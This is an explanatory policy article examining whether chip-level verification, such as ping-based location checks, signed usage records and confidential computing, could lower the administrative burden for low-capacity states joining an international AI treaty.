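# Can verification built into AI chips make it easier for low-capacity states to join an AI agreement?

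## What joining a verifiable AI agreement would demand of a state

A verifiable AI agreement is an agreement among states that includes a way to check whether members follow its rules on AI. None is in force. Researchers have drafted several since 2023, mostly because they fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and the drafts tend to govern AI through its hardware. Training a leading model takes thousands of AI chips, the specialised processors that fill large data centres, such as Nvidia's H100. Only a few companies can make these chips, and they are easier to count than programs or ideas. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full treaty text of fifteen articles, with commentary, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist.

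Each member state would have to know which AI chips are on its territory, where they are and what their owners do with them, and to act when something looks wrong. The agreement's capacity bar is the staff, skills, laws and equipment needed to do this. A low-capacity state is one whose administration could not currently run the registry, monitoring and inspections that an agreement requires. One idea for lowering the bar is to have the chips themselves supply part of the evidence, in a form that someone abroad can check.

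### Keys, attestations and verifiers

The technique uses ordinary digital signatures. A manufacturer places a secret number, the signing key, inside the chip and records a matching number, the public key. The chip uses its signing key to sign messages. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature fits its message, but nobody without the signing key can make one that does. An attestation is a signed message about the chip itself, such as its serial number or the version of the software it started up with. The verifier, which could be a treaty body, a foreign government or a company, receives attestations, checks them and decides whether something is wrong. It can be on another continent, so in principle a state with no cryptographers of its own could host chips that somebody else checks.

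A chip that attests to its location signs the claim with a key, and a valid signature proves only that someone used that key. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call protecting the key the main security issue for such chips, because anyone who extracted it could fake the location. They compare this method with a low-tech one, in which inspectors travel to a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leaves. Inspections of this kind could start at once, but attestation would require new chips, or old ones with a second processor beside them. Either kind probably needs better protection against tampering than chips have had so far.

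### Finding and registering chips

The earliest and loosest treaty text considered here is Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). It would ban any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP) to develop. FLOP are the arithmetic steps researchers count to measure the size of a training run. Members would report how much advanced hardware they hold in large concentrations, and where, but the text gives no figure for "large". Scher and colleagues keep the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling for new training runs, require approval for any run above 10²² FLOP, and set numbers and deadlines for nearly everything else.

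The draft agreement applies to any "covered chip cluster", a set of connected or co-located chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Three standard eight-chip servers in one building exceed that threshold, so the agreement could cover a university or a bank as well as a cloud company. The threshold is based on how long training would take. At half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so sixteen perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At that rate, a training run reaches 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, which makes a forbidden run on undeclared chips possible but impractically slow.

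Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each member would have to locate every such cluster, ensure it is in a declared facility, and file a register with the coalition's technical body. The register would list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and the links between them, and the member would have to update it at least every 90 days. The member would also have to give 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, domestic or international, and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay in the register until they are destroyed under supervision.

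The hard part of keeping a chip registry is finding the chips to list. In the appendix to the draft, Scher and colleagues rate how well eleven ways of finding chips work for clusters of different sizes. Satellites and aircraft work well for clusters of 10,000 chips or more but are of no use at 100. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, the methods still rated very useful to the domestic authorities include mandatory reporting, payments to owners who hand chips over for safekeeping, sting operations and surveillance of the black market. All of these need a working local administration. A state with few chips will mostly have small clusters, which outsiders cannot spot from above, so the work of searching does not shrink in proportion to the number of chips. The draft lets a government call in outside help with the search.

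The timetable looks optimistic too. The whole register is due at 120 days under Article V, but in the appendix's schedule the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips continues for two years. Even a capable state would probably file an incomplete first register.

Paper trails are of limited help. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how an auditor traces a shipment under US export controls. The auditor checks the licence, invoice and purchase order, then the carrier's tracking data, the air waybill or bill of lading, and the warehouse's receiving log. The paper rates the method's effectiveness as low, since people can forge documents and hide behind obscure company structures. To do the same for imports, a customs service would need officers who can recognise an AI server and have access to the importers' books.

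### Reporting use and admitting inspectors

The location of chips does not show how they are being used. Article IV of the 2025 draft therefore requires a member to report every training run above 10²² operations before it starts, with all the training code, all the data and an estimate of the total computation. On-site inspectors from the United States and China then approve the run in writing or refuse it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) includes a similar rule, under which inspectors read the code of training runs on monitored clusters to look for novel methods. Few people anywhere can do this well, but the 2025 draft assigns the work to the technical body and the two powers, so a low-capacity state does not need that expertise. The state must still have the legal power to make a company hand over its code, and it must halt any forbidden run it discovers. A country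 without AI developers may go years without having to do either.

Monitoring of the chips in daily use would not lie idle. Members accept continuous on-site verification at every declared facility. Article VII names six kinds of method:

- inspectors in person
- tamper-proof cameras
- measurements of power, heat and network traffic
- mechanisms on the chip
- declarations by the operator
- rerunning a declared job to see whether the result matches

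If the technical body finds that the available methods give too little assurance, the owner has to switch the hardware off. So a country where monitoring works badly risks losing the use of its chips, even if nobody there has broken a rule.

A state would also have to accept challenge inspections, which are visits to a site under suspicion. It must grant access within 24 hours of a request, up to 20 times a year. To do this, it must issue visas within a day, give inspectors a legal right to enter private premises, provide escorts, and have rules to protect the information inspectors see. Scher and colleagues also suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights, which may rule out some sites in poorly connected countries.

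Inspecting chips takes skill and an accurate registry. Avellar and Grunewald point out that inspectors can confirm the right chips are present only if they already have a record of which chips should be there. They also describe a 2026 US indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors allege that the men illegally shipped servers to China and replaced them with non-working replicas that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check the credentials of everyone present, test whether the machines run, and look for signs of tampering on the labels.

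The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the US export controls, struggles with its workload. The administration has requested $450 million for it for fiscal year 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald judge that even this would leave it short of resources. The comparison is imperfect because the bureau follows controlled goods around the world, while a small state would watch only its own territory. Still, it suggests that money alone does not quickly give a state the capacity it needs.

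### Suspicions and penalties

If one member raises a concern about another, the 2025 draft gives the second member 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain. Each member also creates or empowers a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers working near forbidden topics, penalizes those who research the topics themselves, and runs a secure channel for reporting accidental discoveries. The member passes any laws needed for these penalties, protects whistleblowers from retaliation, and offers them asylum.

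Miotti asks for less paperwork here and more readiness. Members would investigate credible threats, report suspects to the UN Security Council, and write emergency plans for halting dangerous AI development. They would test the plans regularly, for instance to show that they can stop a training run before it crosses the cap or immediately afterwards. For a state with one modest data centre, the plan might amount to a telephone number and the authority to cut the power, but the state would still need an official to take the call and exercise that authority.

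Under the 2025 draft, the members of the Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, pay the regular budget. Membership fees therefore don't keep a small state from joining, but it does have to pay for its own administration.

These two texts would give members fairly typical duties. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the 2025 draft. Seven include a registry of chip locations, seven include on-site inspectors, six include challenge inspections and five include reports on the use of computing power, but only four include verification mechanisms on the chip. The comparison does not cover legal and sovereignty problems or what these measures would cost a government. The drafts set duties and deadlines but contain little about staffing, so the needs in the following table are inferences from the duties.

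| Task | Staff and skills | Law | Equipment and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Investigators; customs officers who can recognise AI hardware | Duty on owners to declare; powers of search | Sales, import and electricity records |
| Keep the chip registry | Registrars; a data manager | Duty to report sales, moves and scrapping | Secure database; serial numbers |
| Report use | Engineers who understand training runs and operators' logs | Power to demand code and logs from companies | Meters, cameras, a secure channel to the treaty body |
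| Admit inspectors | Escorts; technicians who know the site | Right of entry within 24 hours; fast visas; confidentiality rules | Site plans; transport |
| Follow up suspicions | A permanently staffed contact office; investigators | Power to question and to seize; protection of whistleblowers | Protected reporting line |
| Stop and punish breaches | Prosecutors and judges; officials with emergency authority | Offences and penalties | Means of cutting power to a site |

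### Where the chips are

The burden of these tasks depends on how many chips a state has, and most states seem to have very few. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites a 2024 study in which Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins found public cloud regions in only 39 countries. A cloud region is a group of large, linked data centres that customers can rent capacity in. Thirty of those countries had regions with GPUs, the graphics processors that make up most AI chips. The United States and China together had 49 of these GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52.

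Newer counts show little change in the number of countries. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, counts 32 countries with data centres for advanced AI. The latest study, described in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 cloud regions, 132 of them with AI chips, in 33 countries. Only 24 of these countries have infrastructure for training. The counts may not cover the same cloud companies, so the rise from 101 GPU regions to 132 is only a rough guide to growth. About 160 of the 193 UN members do not appear in the counts.

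Computing power is spread even more unevenly. Gomes reports estimates that roughly three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance is in the United States and about 15 percent is in China, which leaves about a tenth for all other countries.

A country with no cloud region may still have AI chips. The cloud counts leave out machines that ministries, universities and private firms run for themselves, and 16 H100s are a tiny fraction of a cloud region. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which about 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners outside China. Some of those chips may well be in countries with no cloud region. A government must therefore look for chips before it declares that it has nothing to register. It would have a starting point, because Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an open database,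 updated in November 2026, that estimates the distribution of AI chips from customs and production data.

Governments and their partners announced more sovereign AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Washington think tank CNAS. The Middle East and East Asia account for more than 80 percent of the tracked total, so the poorest states are mostly left out of this growth.

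Scher and colleagues argue that a halt to dangerous AI development has to cover every country, including low-capacity states, because otherwise the work passes to the next most capable actor outside the agreement. Scher and Thiergart observe, however, that concentrating chips in fewer places reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues also has members refuse, as a rule, to sell AI chips to non-members. Under such a rule, the capacity required to join would help decide which countries may buy AI chips. A state with no chips today would therefore have a strong reason to meet that requirement before trying to buy any.

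### The three premises

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sorted ten ways of checking an agreement by whose cooperation they need. Five are open to a foreign government acting alone, such as satellite images and customs data. Three are inspections, which need the host's permission. The last two, location tracking and automatic reporting by the chip, need rules about the hardware. The hope for low-capacity states is that these last two could carry much of the load that would otherwise fall on national registrars, engineers and inspectors. That hope depends on three premises:

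1. Chips can produce the evidence. Their attestations must show where they are and enough about what they are doing, and must stay credible when the owner has a reason to cheat.
2. Others can check it. A verifier outside the state must be able to receive the attestations, test them and recognise a problem, without the state having to supply the experts.
3. What remains for the state is small enough to manage.

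If the first premise fails, inspectors and cameras are needed again. Scher and colleagues expect to need them at the start anyway, because they think owners could bypass today's remote monitoring. If the second fails, the evidence exists, but the state has to hire people who can interpret it, and a low-capacity state lacks such people. In the 2025 draft, the technical body would be the outside verifier, alongside the United States and China, which run their own verification efforts.

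The third premise is a matter of degree, and counting chips does not settle it. One official could keep a registry with four entries, but a right to enter a private data centre within 24 hours requires the same legislation however many entries the registry has.

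## Checking where a chip is by timing its replies

A chip registry records only a declared location, so a verifier abroad needs some way to test it. A satellite receiver beside the chip would not stop an owner who wants to cheat, as Brass and Aarne (2024) explain in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. GPS signals often fail to reach chips inside data centres, and they are easy to fake because they are unencrypted. One research team faked them for about $200. Another, from the University of Texas, used fake signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course while its instruments showed nothing wrong. Internet addresses are also unreliable, because an owner can route the chip's traffic through a computer somewhere else.

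Brass and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) with US export controls in mind, recommended timing instead. In ping-based (or delay-based) location verification, a trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby, whatever its owner declares.

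### From a challenge to a distance

A more detailed description comes from an undated technical outline, confusingly also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which draws on interviews with seven professors. A check goes roughly like this:

1. The owner sets the data centre's firewall to let the landmark servers' messages through. Most firewalls would block them.
2. The chip connects to one landmark and proves its identity with a certificate that the manufacturer stored in it. That landmark gives the chip's network address to other landmarks near the declared location.
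3. Each landmark sends a challenge, which includes a fresh random number so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and starts its clock.
4. The chip signs the challenge with its signing key and sends it back.
5. The landmark stops the clock, checks the signature and converts the time into a maximum distance.
6. The verifier combines the distances and compares the resulting area with the declared place.

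Most AI chips cannot handle network traffic themselves, so the server's ordinary processor relays the messages. That processor must not be able to produce the signatures, or an owner could leave the server at the declared site and run the AI chip elsewhere. Anyone who extracted the signing key could do the same. Tee and Happel try to remove this weakness in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) by recognising each chip from its physical quirks.

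The conversion from time to distance takes one line:

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Here d is the distance between the landmark and the chip, v is the highest speed at which the signal could travel, and RTT is the round-trip time. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and about 300 km per millisecond in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal averaged at most 5 milliseconds in each direction, so the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark at fibre speed or 1,500 km at vacuum speed. The bound holds even if the outward and return routes differ, since neither can be shorter than a straight line.

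The formula counts the whole delay as distance, including the time the message waits in router queues and the time the chip takes to sign it. At fibre speed, every extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to the bound.

Brass and Aarne tried the calculation on real internet timings between Japan and China. Suppose a company declares that a chip is in Tokyo, and the nearest landmark is in Osaka. The one-way time between data centres in the two cities averaged 4.665 milliseconds, which puts the chip within 933 km of Osaka and so outside China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the one-way time would be 24.24 milliseconds, which only puts the chip within 4,848 km of Osaka. The verifier could not then rule out China, but the reading would not prove that the chip is there, because a chip in Tokyo with a very poor connection could produce the same one.

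Radio and laser links can carry signals faster than fibre does, so a cautious verifier would set v to the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed. But the bound for the Tokyo chip then grows to 1,400 km, just enough to reach Shanghai. After some experiments with real timings, Brass and Aarne guessed that a verifier using this stricter speed would fail to clear honest chips quite often, perhaps in more than half of cases.

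### Narrowing the area

Each reply time places the chip inside a circle around a landmark, so with several landmarks the chip must be where the circles overlap. For example, two landmarks might be 1,500 km apart, and a chip might reply to the first in 10 milliseconds and to the second in 6. If signals travel at fibre speed, the chip is within 1,000 km of the first and 600 km of the second. These circles overlap in a lens about 100 km wide and 540 km long. A third landmark off to one side could shorten the lens.

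In practice, the circles are usually much larger than they need to be, because internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. In Brass and Aarne's example, a message from Moscow to New York might pass through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, travelling 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km.

The landmarks can correct for some of this by timing messages among themselves, since they know how far apart they are. The technical outline adopts a method by Sheng and colleagues (2024), which fits a curve giving the greatest likely distance for each delay, with about 95 percent of the measured pairs falling within it. Each landmark then times the chip about 20 times and keeps the fastest result, which removes most of the delay caused by temporary congestion. Some routes are also faster in one direction than the other, and the outline cites a method by Abdou, Matrawy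 and van Oorschot (2015) for measuring the two directions separately.

Calibration makes the area smaller but weakens the guarantee, because it replaces the plain formula, which is based on physics, with a curve based on how the internet behaved when it was last measured. Even then, about one pair in twenty did not fit the curve.

### Slowing the reply or speeding it up

Any owner can slow a chip's replies, but this achieves little against the plain formula, because a late reply only widens the circle in which the chip could be. Delay cannot make a chip in Shanghai appear to be near Osaka. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) points out that if the owner slows every reply, the area may grow to cover much of the globe, which is itself a warning sign. Brass and Aarne suggest a fixed time limit, after which the chip has failed to prove where it is.

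Adding delay helps a cheat more when the false location is close to the real one, or when the verifier relies on estimates rather than hard limits. Brass and Aarne give the example of a chip declared in Gdańsk, Poland, but running about 100 km away in the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad. With a small delay, the area where the chip could be would include both places. They also cite experiments by Gill and colleagues (2010) in which added delays moved a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection.

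An owner could speed up the reply by leasing dark fibre, cable that has been laid but is not in use, to avoid the detours and queues of the public internet. Brass and Aarne put the price of a link from Kaliningrad to Gdańsk at $7,800 to $117,000 a month. Such a link can make the calibrated curve inaccurate, because the curve assumes ordinary, slower traffic. The bound at fibre speed still holds, since light moves no faster in leased fibre than in any other. The verifier therefore has to choose between a small area that a well-funded cheat can shift and a larger one that is much harder to falsify.

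A third attack targets the landmark servers. Jiang and colleagues (2021) manipulated one-third of them and shifted an estimated location by about 700 km. Sheng and colleagues' method tolerates some corrupted landmarks, but someone still has to guard the servers.

Brass and Aarne put the harder cases of treaty verification in their most demanding class, in which the opponent has large resources and does not mind being caught. A low-capacity state is unlikely to be that opponent, but a foreign government or company might be if it placed its chips there hoping for weak supervision.

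### Accuracy, cost and early use

The most thorough comparison of methods so far is *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They reviewed five ways of finding out where an exported chip is: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Only physical inspections and ping-based verification met all four of their criteria, which were that a method be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. In an interview with Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Feldgoise explained that the other methods fell short on security and that some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

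The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timing did. This strongly supports using timing as a first filter, at least for the problem CSET studied, in which one rich country looks for its exports around the world. Timing's advantage grows with the number of chips, so a state with two small data centres might find it cheaper to send someone to look, unless it could use a landmark network that other members had already paid for. CSET would still keep physical inspections to follow up leads.

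Accuracy depends on the number of landmarks and the quality of the networks. According to the technical outline, Kohls and Diaz (2022) located computers in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks, and Sheng and colleagues achieved similar precision in the United States with 450. Brass and Aarne mention an algorithm with a median error below 10 km, given excellent coverage. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports CSET's figure as about 20 miles (32 km) at best. At that resolution, the method cannot reliably tell neighbouring data centres apart.

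The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be in a declared facility, but timing can confirm at most that they are in or around the right city. If someone moved the chips to an undeclared warehouse across town, the reply times might not change enough to notice.

The cost of a landmark network depends on what it has to show. In 2024 Brass and Aarne expected several dozen landmarks to be enough, at under $1 million to set up and run for several years. They allowed $1,500 to $3,000 to install each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. But these landmarks only had to show that a chip was outside restricted countries such as China or Russia. Since Africa and South America are far from both, a few landmarks on each continent would do. Checking that a chip is near a particular declared site takes a much denser network. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer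 than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. At the 2024 prices, 500 landmarks would cost roughly $4 million to $11 million over three years, about the price of 120 to 360 H100 chips.

Those figures don't include the cost of staff to run the system and investigate its alerts. CSET calls the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial", which is probably the safer description.

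The technology is also moving from design into use. In March 2026 the US semiconductor industry's trade association called mandatory chip tracking "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, which would require such tracking, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its own tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool locates chips using server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

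Fleet Intelligence is deployed on more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but that is only about half a percent of the world's frontier AI chips, by the estimate Koopmanschap and Barten cite. Nvidia's announcement includes no accuracy figure, and the company will keep sending people to customers' sites to check.

Older chips are also a problem. Brass and Aarne thought in 2024 that a firmware update could probably add location checks to the H100, but Voltgrid News reports that the attestation behind Fleet Intelligence works only on two later generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. An H100 would therefore be a legacy chip for this purpose, meaning one already in use that lacks a feature the agreement requires. States with small budgets may well own older or second-hand chips, so they could be among the last to benefit.

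### Long routes and weak connections

The European and US results come from places with dense networks and plenty of servers to use as landmarks. According to the technical outline, internet providers in regions with less developed infrastructure may send even domestic traffic through other countries. This can ruin the measurement.

Suppose a chip in Kampala, Uganda, replies to a landmark in Nairobi, Kenya, about 500 km away. Over a direct fibre, the round trip would take 5 milliseconds. If the two sites' internet providers exchange traffic only in London, the signal travels some 13,300 km each way and the round trip takes at least 133 milliseconds. That time shows only that the chip is within 13,300 km of Nairobi, a circle that includes all of Africa, Europe and Asia. The measurement therefore does almost nothing to confirm the owner's claim that the chip is in Kampala, even though the claim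 is true.

Rich countries have such routes too. Brass and Aarne found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A verifier can't use a round trip above 200 milliseconds to narrow down a chip's location, because a signal in fibre could travel 20,000 km each way in that time, and no two places on Earth are further apart than that.

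These errors mostly cast doubt on chips that are where their owners say they are, because a detour can make a chip look as if it might be anywhere but cannot make a distant chip look near. Resolving that doubt would be hardest for the states with the least capacity. The 2025 draft gives a member only days to answer a concern, and a government with few network engineers could spend them trying to work out why its traffic goes through London. The outline suggests repeating measurements over hours or days, tracing the route of the messages, and asking the internet provider about its network. Repeated measurements do not help if the detour is permanent. The other two remedies need someone who understands the local network, though that person could work for the verifier.

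A landmark close to the chip would help more. The outline recommends placing landmarks in data centres that connect directly to the chip user's internet provider. If a landmark in the same city got a reply within a millisecond, the chip would have to be within 100 km, assuming the signal travelled at fibre speed. This would hold however bad the country's international links were. A state whose AI chips are in one or two cities might need only one or two well-placed servers, and the hardware would cost a few thousand dollars.

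Someone would still have to find a place to host the landmark server. The outline proposes renting servers from cloud companies and content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites near their readers. Most states have no large public cloud region, so the server may end up in a local data centre, possibly the one that houses the chips. Brass and Aarne warn that a landmark within an adversary's reach is easier to take over. A treaty body could put a sealed machine in a more neutral building, such as a UN office, if the connection there is good.

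Timing is also too imprecise near some borders. Kinshasa and Brazzaville, the capitals of two different countries, face each other across the Congo River. With an error of at least 32 km, timing could not show which government is responsible for a chip in either city. For sites near borders, the outline proposes more landmarks, or an antenna that receives authenticated signals from Galileo, the European satellite system. An antenna might also suit a site with poor internet routes, because the position would not depend on them. But it would need the owner's cooperation, and Brass and Aarne caution that someone may be able to record even a protected satellite signal and replay it elsewhere.

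Despite these problems, the division of labour looks good for a low-capacity state. CSET recommends that a certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, and that a single organisation know where every chip is meant to be and check that it is there, even after the chip changes hands. CSET had US regulators in mind, but a treaty body could adopt the same arrangement. The chip's owner would open the firewall, and the outside operator would do the measuring. The state would not need its own cryptographers or landmark network, though the declared locations would still have to come from a registry.

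### Silent chips and unknown users

Landmarks produce only a few kinds of reading, and very different situations can lie behind the same one.

| Situation | What the landmarks record |
|---|---|
| Chip at its declared site with a good connection | Quick replies |
| Chip moved to an undeclared building across town | Quick replies |
| Chip at its declared site, rented to a customer abroad | Quick replies |
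| Chip at its declared site, with traffic taking a detour | Slow replies |
| Chip smuggled to another continent | Slow replies |
| Chip in storage, in transit or switched off | No reply |
| Chip at its declared site during a power or network failure | No reply |

Timing checks leave a gap during storage and transport, and chips are most likely to go missing while being moved. Avellar and Grunewald note that delay-based checks reveal little until the chips are in operation. They suggest using timing to detect anomalies first, then following up by video or in person. The technical outline would also require owners to report events such as resale and scrapping, which brings back some of the paperwork.

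Where power and connections are reliable, a chip that stops replying after a year of daily replies is worth investigating. In a country with frequent power cuts, or one that depends on a single submarine cable, hundreds of chips may stop replying at once for innocent reasons. A verifier would be overwhelmed if it investigated every case, but if it ignored them, smugglers could blame outages for the chips they had moved.

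An owner can also disconnect a chip on purpose and keep using it, since a training run needs no outside connection once the data are in place. Some ministries and laboratories have legitimate reasons to isolate their machines from the internet. A chip could be made to slow down or stop after missing its checks, which would discourage owners from disconnecting it. The technical outline recommends delaying such measures until thorough tests have shown that the location system is accurate and secure. That caution seems right because detours and outages can affect the readings, especially in countries with poor networks.

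The landmarks can't detect chips that never take part, such as legacy chips and hardware from manufacturers outside the scheme. Ping-based verification can therefore check entries in a registry, but it won't find an unlisted cluster of older chips in a university basement.

A chip's location also does not reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving a US company's customers in the region or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. The article concludes that tracking at scale is not feasible. That is too pessimistic about the technology, given Nvidia's deployment and CSET's results, but the point about users is still correct, and Voltgrid News lists the same limit among CSET's findings.

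The method reveals little, partly by design. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, told AI Frontiers that the timing doesn't show what a customer is doing with a chip, which makes the method easier for owners and host governments to accept. For the same reason, a chip in Kampala could train a forbidden model for a customer on another continent and still reply to every challenge on time.

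## Recording what a chip does and limiting what it may do

Timing shows roughly where a chip is but not what it is doing, so a verifier also needs evidence of use. A usage attestation is a signed record of how much or what kind of computation a chip has done. Such records could replace much of the work of checking the training reports that members file under the 2025 draft agreement. Some designs also let a chip run at full speed only while it holds a valid permission.

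### From operations to a signed total

Nobody has built the whole process yet, but Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe most of the parts in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Suppose a company trains a model for ten days on 64 H100s. The process might go like this:

1. Each chip counts the operations it performs.
2. Every hour, the chip signs a record containing its serial number, the time, the count, and hashes of the model data it started and finished with. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, but nobody can reconstruct the file from it.
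3. The company feeds the records into a program that it and the verifier have both inspected, running on hardware that protects the program from interference.
4. The program checks the signatures, adds up the counts and compares the total with the treaty's limit.
5. The hardware signs the result, and nothing else leaves it.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, this run comes to about 5.5 × 10²² operations, which is above the 2025 draft's approval threshold of 10²² but below its ceiling of 10²⁴. The verifier receives a signed statement that the total is under the ceiling, but does not see the model, the data or the exact count.

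Models can share ancestors, so adding up their histories can count the same operations twice. Say a company uses 6 × 10²³ operations on a base model and then 2 × 10²³ on each of two specialised versions. Each version has a history of 8 × 10²³ operations, which is within the ceiling. The two histories add up to 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, but that sum counts the base model twice, and the chips performed only 10²⁴. The hashes prevent this error by showing that both versions started from the same file.

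The records must also be complete, because an operator who breaks the rules will leave out the records that show it. Scher and Thiergart describe a check called compute accounting, in which the data centre shows that its declared work leaves too few spare chip-hours for a violation. In 30 days, 64 H100s can perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations. If signed records cover 95 percent of their time, the unrecorded 5 percent is enough for about 8 × 10²¹ operations, just below the approval threshold. After two months with the same gap, the unrecorded time would be enough for an unapproved run above the threshold.

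In a country with frequent power cuts, gaps like this would be normal. A counter that keeps its running total when the power fails would explain many of them, since equal readings before and after an outage show that the chip did nothing in between.

### Counters that chips already have

The cheapest way to meter a chip is to use the counters already built into it. H100s track operations, memory accesses, power and traffic between chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026), a review of 20 mechanisms. But engineers designed these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest form of metering against an owner who cheats, though good enough for a regulator dealing with cooperative companies.

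Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which also checks locations, is the closest tool in wide use to this kind of recording. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* describes graphs of each machine's utilisation, temperature and power, and a separate integrity check of the GPU. According to daily.dev, the tool is free for owners of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and its monitoring program is open source. That program runs on the server, so an owner who controls the server could probably falsify the usage figures even if the integrity check is sound.

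For a low-capacity state with honest operators, a dashboard like this could still replace a lot of form-filling, and an official could read it with little training. But high utilisation shows only that a chip is busy, not whether it is training a model, answering customers' questions or simulating the weather.

### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor. Even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter the code and data inside it. When the environment starts, the hardware attests to which software has been loaded, and the verifier can compare that software with the version it approved. Nvidia sells this feature as Confidential Computing, mostly to companies that want to keep their data secret from the operator of the data centre they rent.

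Under a treaty, the same feature could prove that an approved program did the counting. It could also allow a safety test to run on a secret model and release only the result. Baker and colleagues mention a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute used such technology for confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

Until recently, the main technical objection was that the protection worked only on single GPUs. Ansari still described this limit in April 2026, citing a 2024 source, but newer hardware has removed it. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran protected workloads on pairs of Nvidia B300s that exchanged 510 gigabytes a second. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested up to eight B200s and found that protection slowed training by 10 to 13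 percent.

Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin NVL72, encrypts the links among 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors in a single rack, according to VentureBeat. It is already in production, and *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* lists CoreWeave, Lambda and Oracle among the first adopters. One such rack could hold all of a small country's advanced chips. Larger runs span many racks, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure protected traffic between separate servers.

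Yin and Wang found that the software controlling the links between B300s is outside the attestation, so a verifier has to trust the host's account of how the chips are connected. This matters because a usage total is only as accurate as the list of chips it covers. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, suggest encrypting the links in a way that also proves which chips are connected.

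A second difficulty is that protected mode switches off the usual tools for profiling a GPU's work, because a spy could use them to infer secrets. A treaty meter would probably have to be part of the protected software, so the chipmaker would have to write it or let others do so.

Cloud companies would also have to offer the feature in the services their customers use. *Beyond Training* (2026) looks at attesting inference, the everyday use of a finished model. In principle, a protected chip can prove which model produced a given answer. Google and Amazon both sell protected computing, but neither extends it to the services customers use to query the AI models they host.

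How much protection slows a system also depends on local skill. Asad and Grunseid measured a slowdown of 1 to 3 percent for inference on well-configured systems, but 30 to 40 percent with standard software that nobody had adjusted. Yin and Wang cut the time to load one large model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by rewriting the loader. A university with one part-time administrator would be more likely to get the larger slowdown, unless the treaty body or the manufacturer supplied a ready-made configuration.

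### A guarantee processor beside the chip

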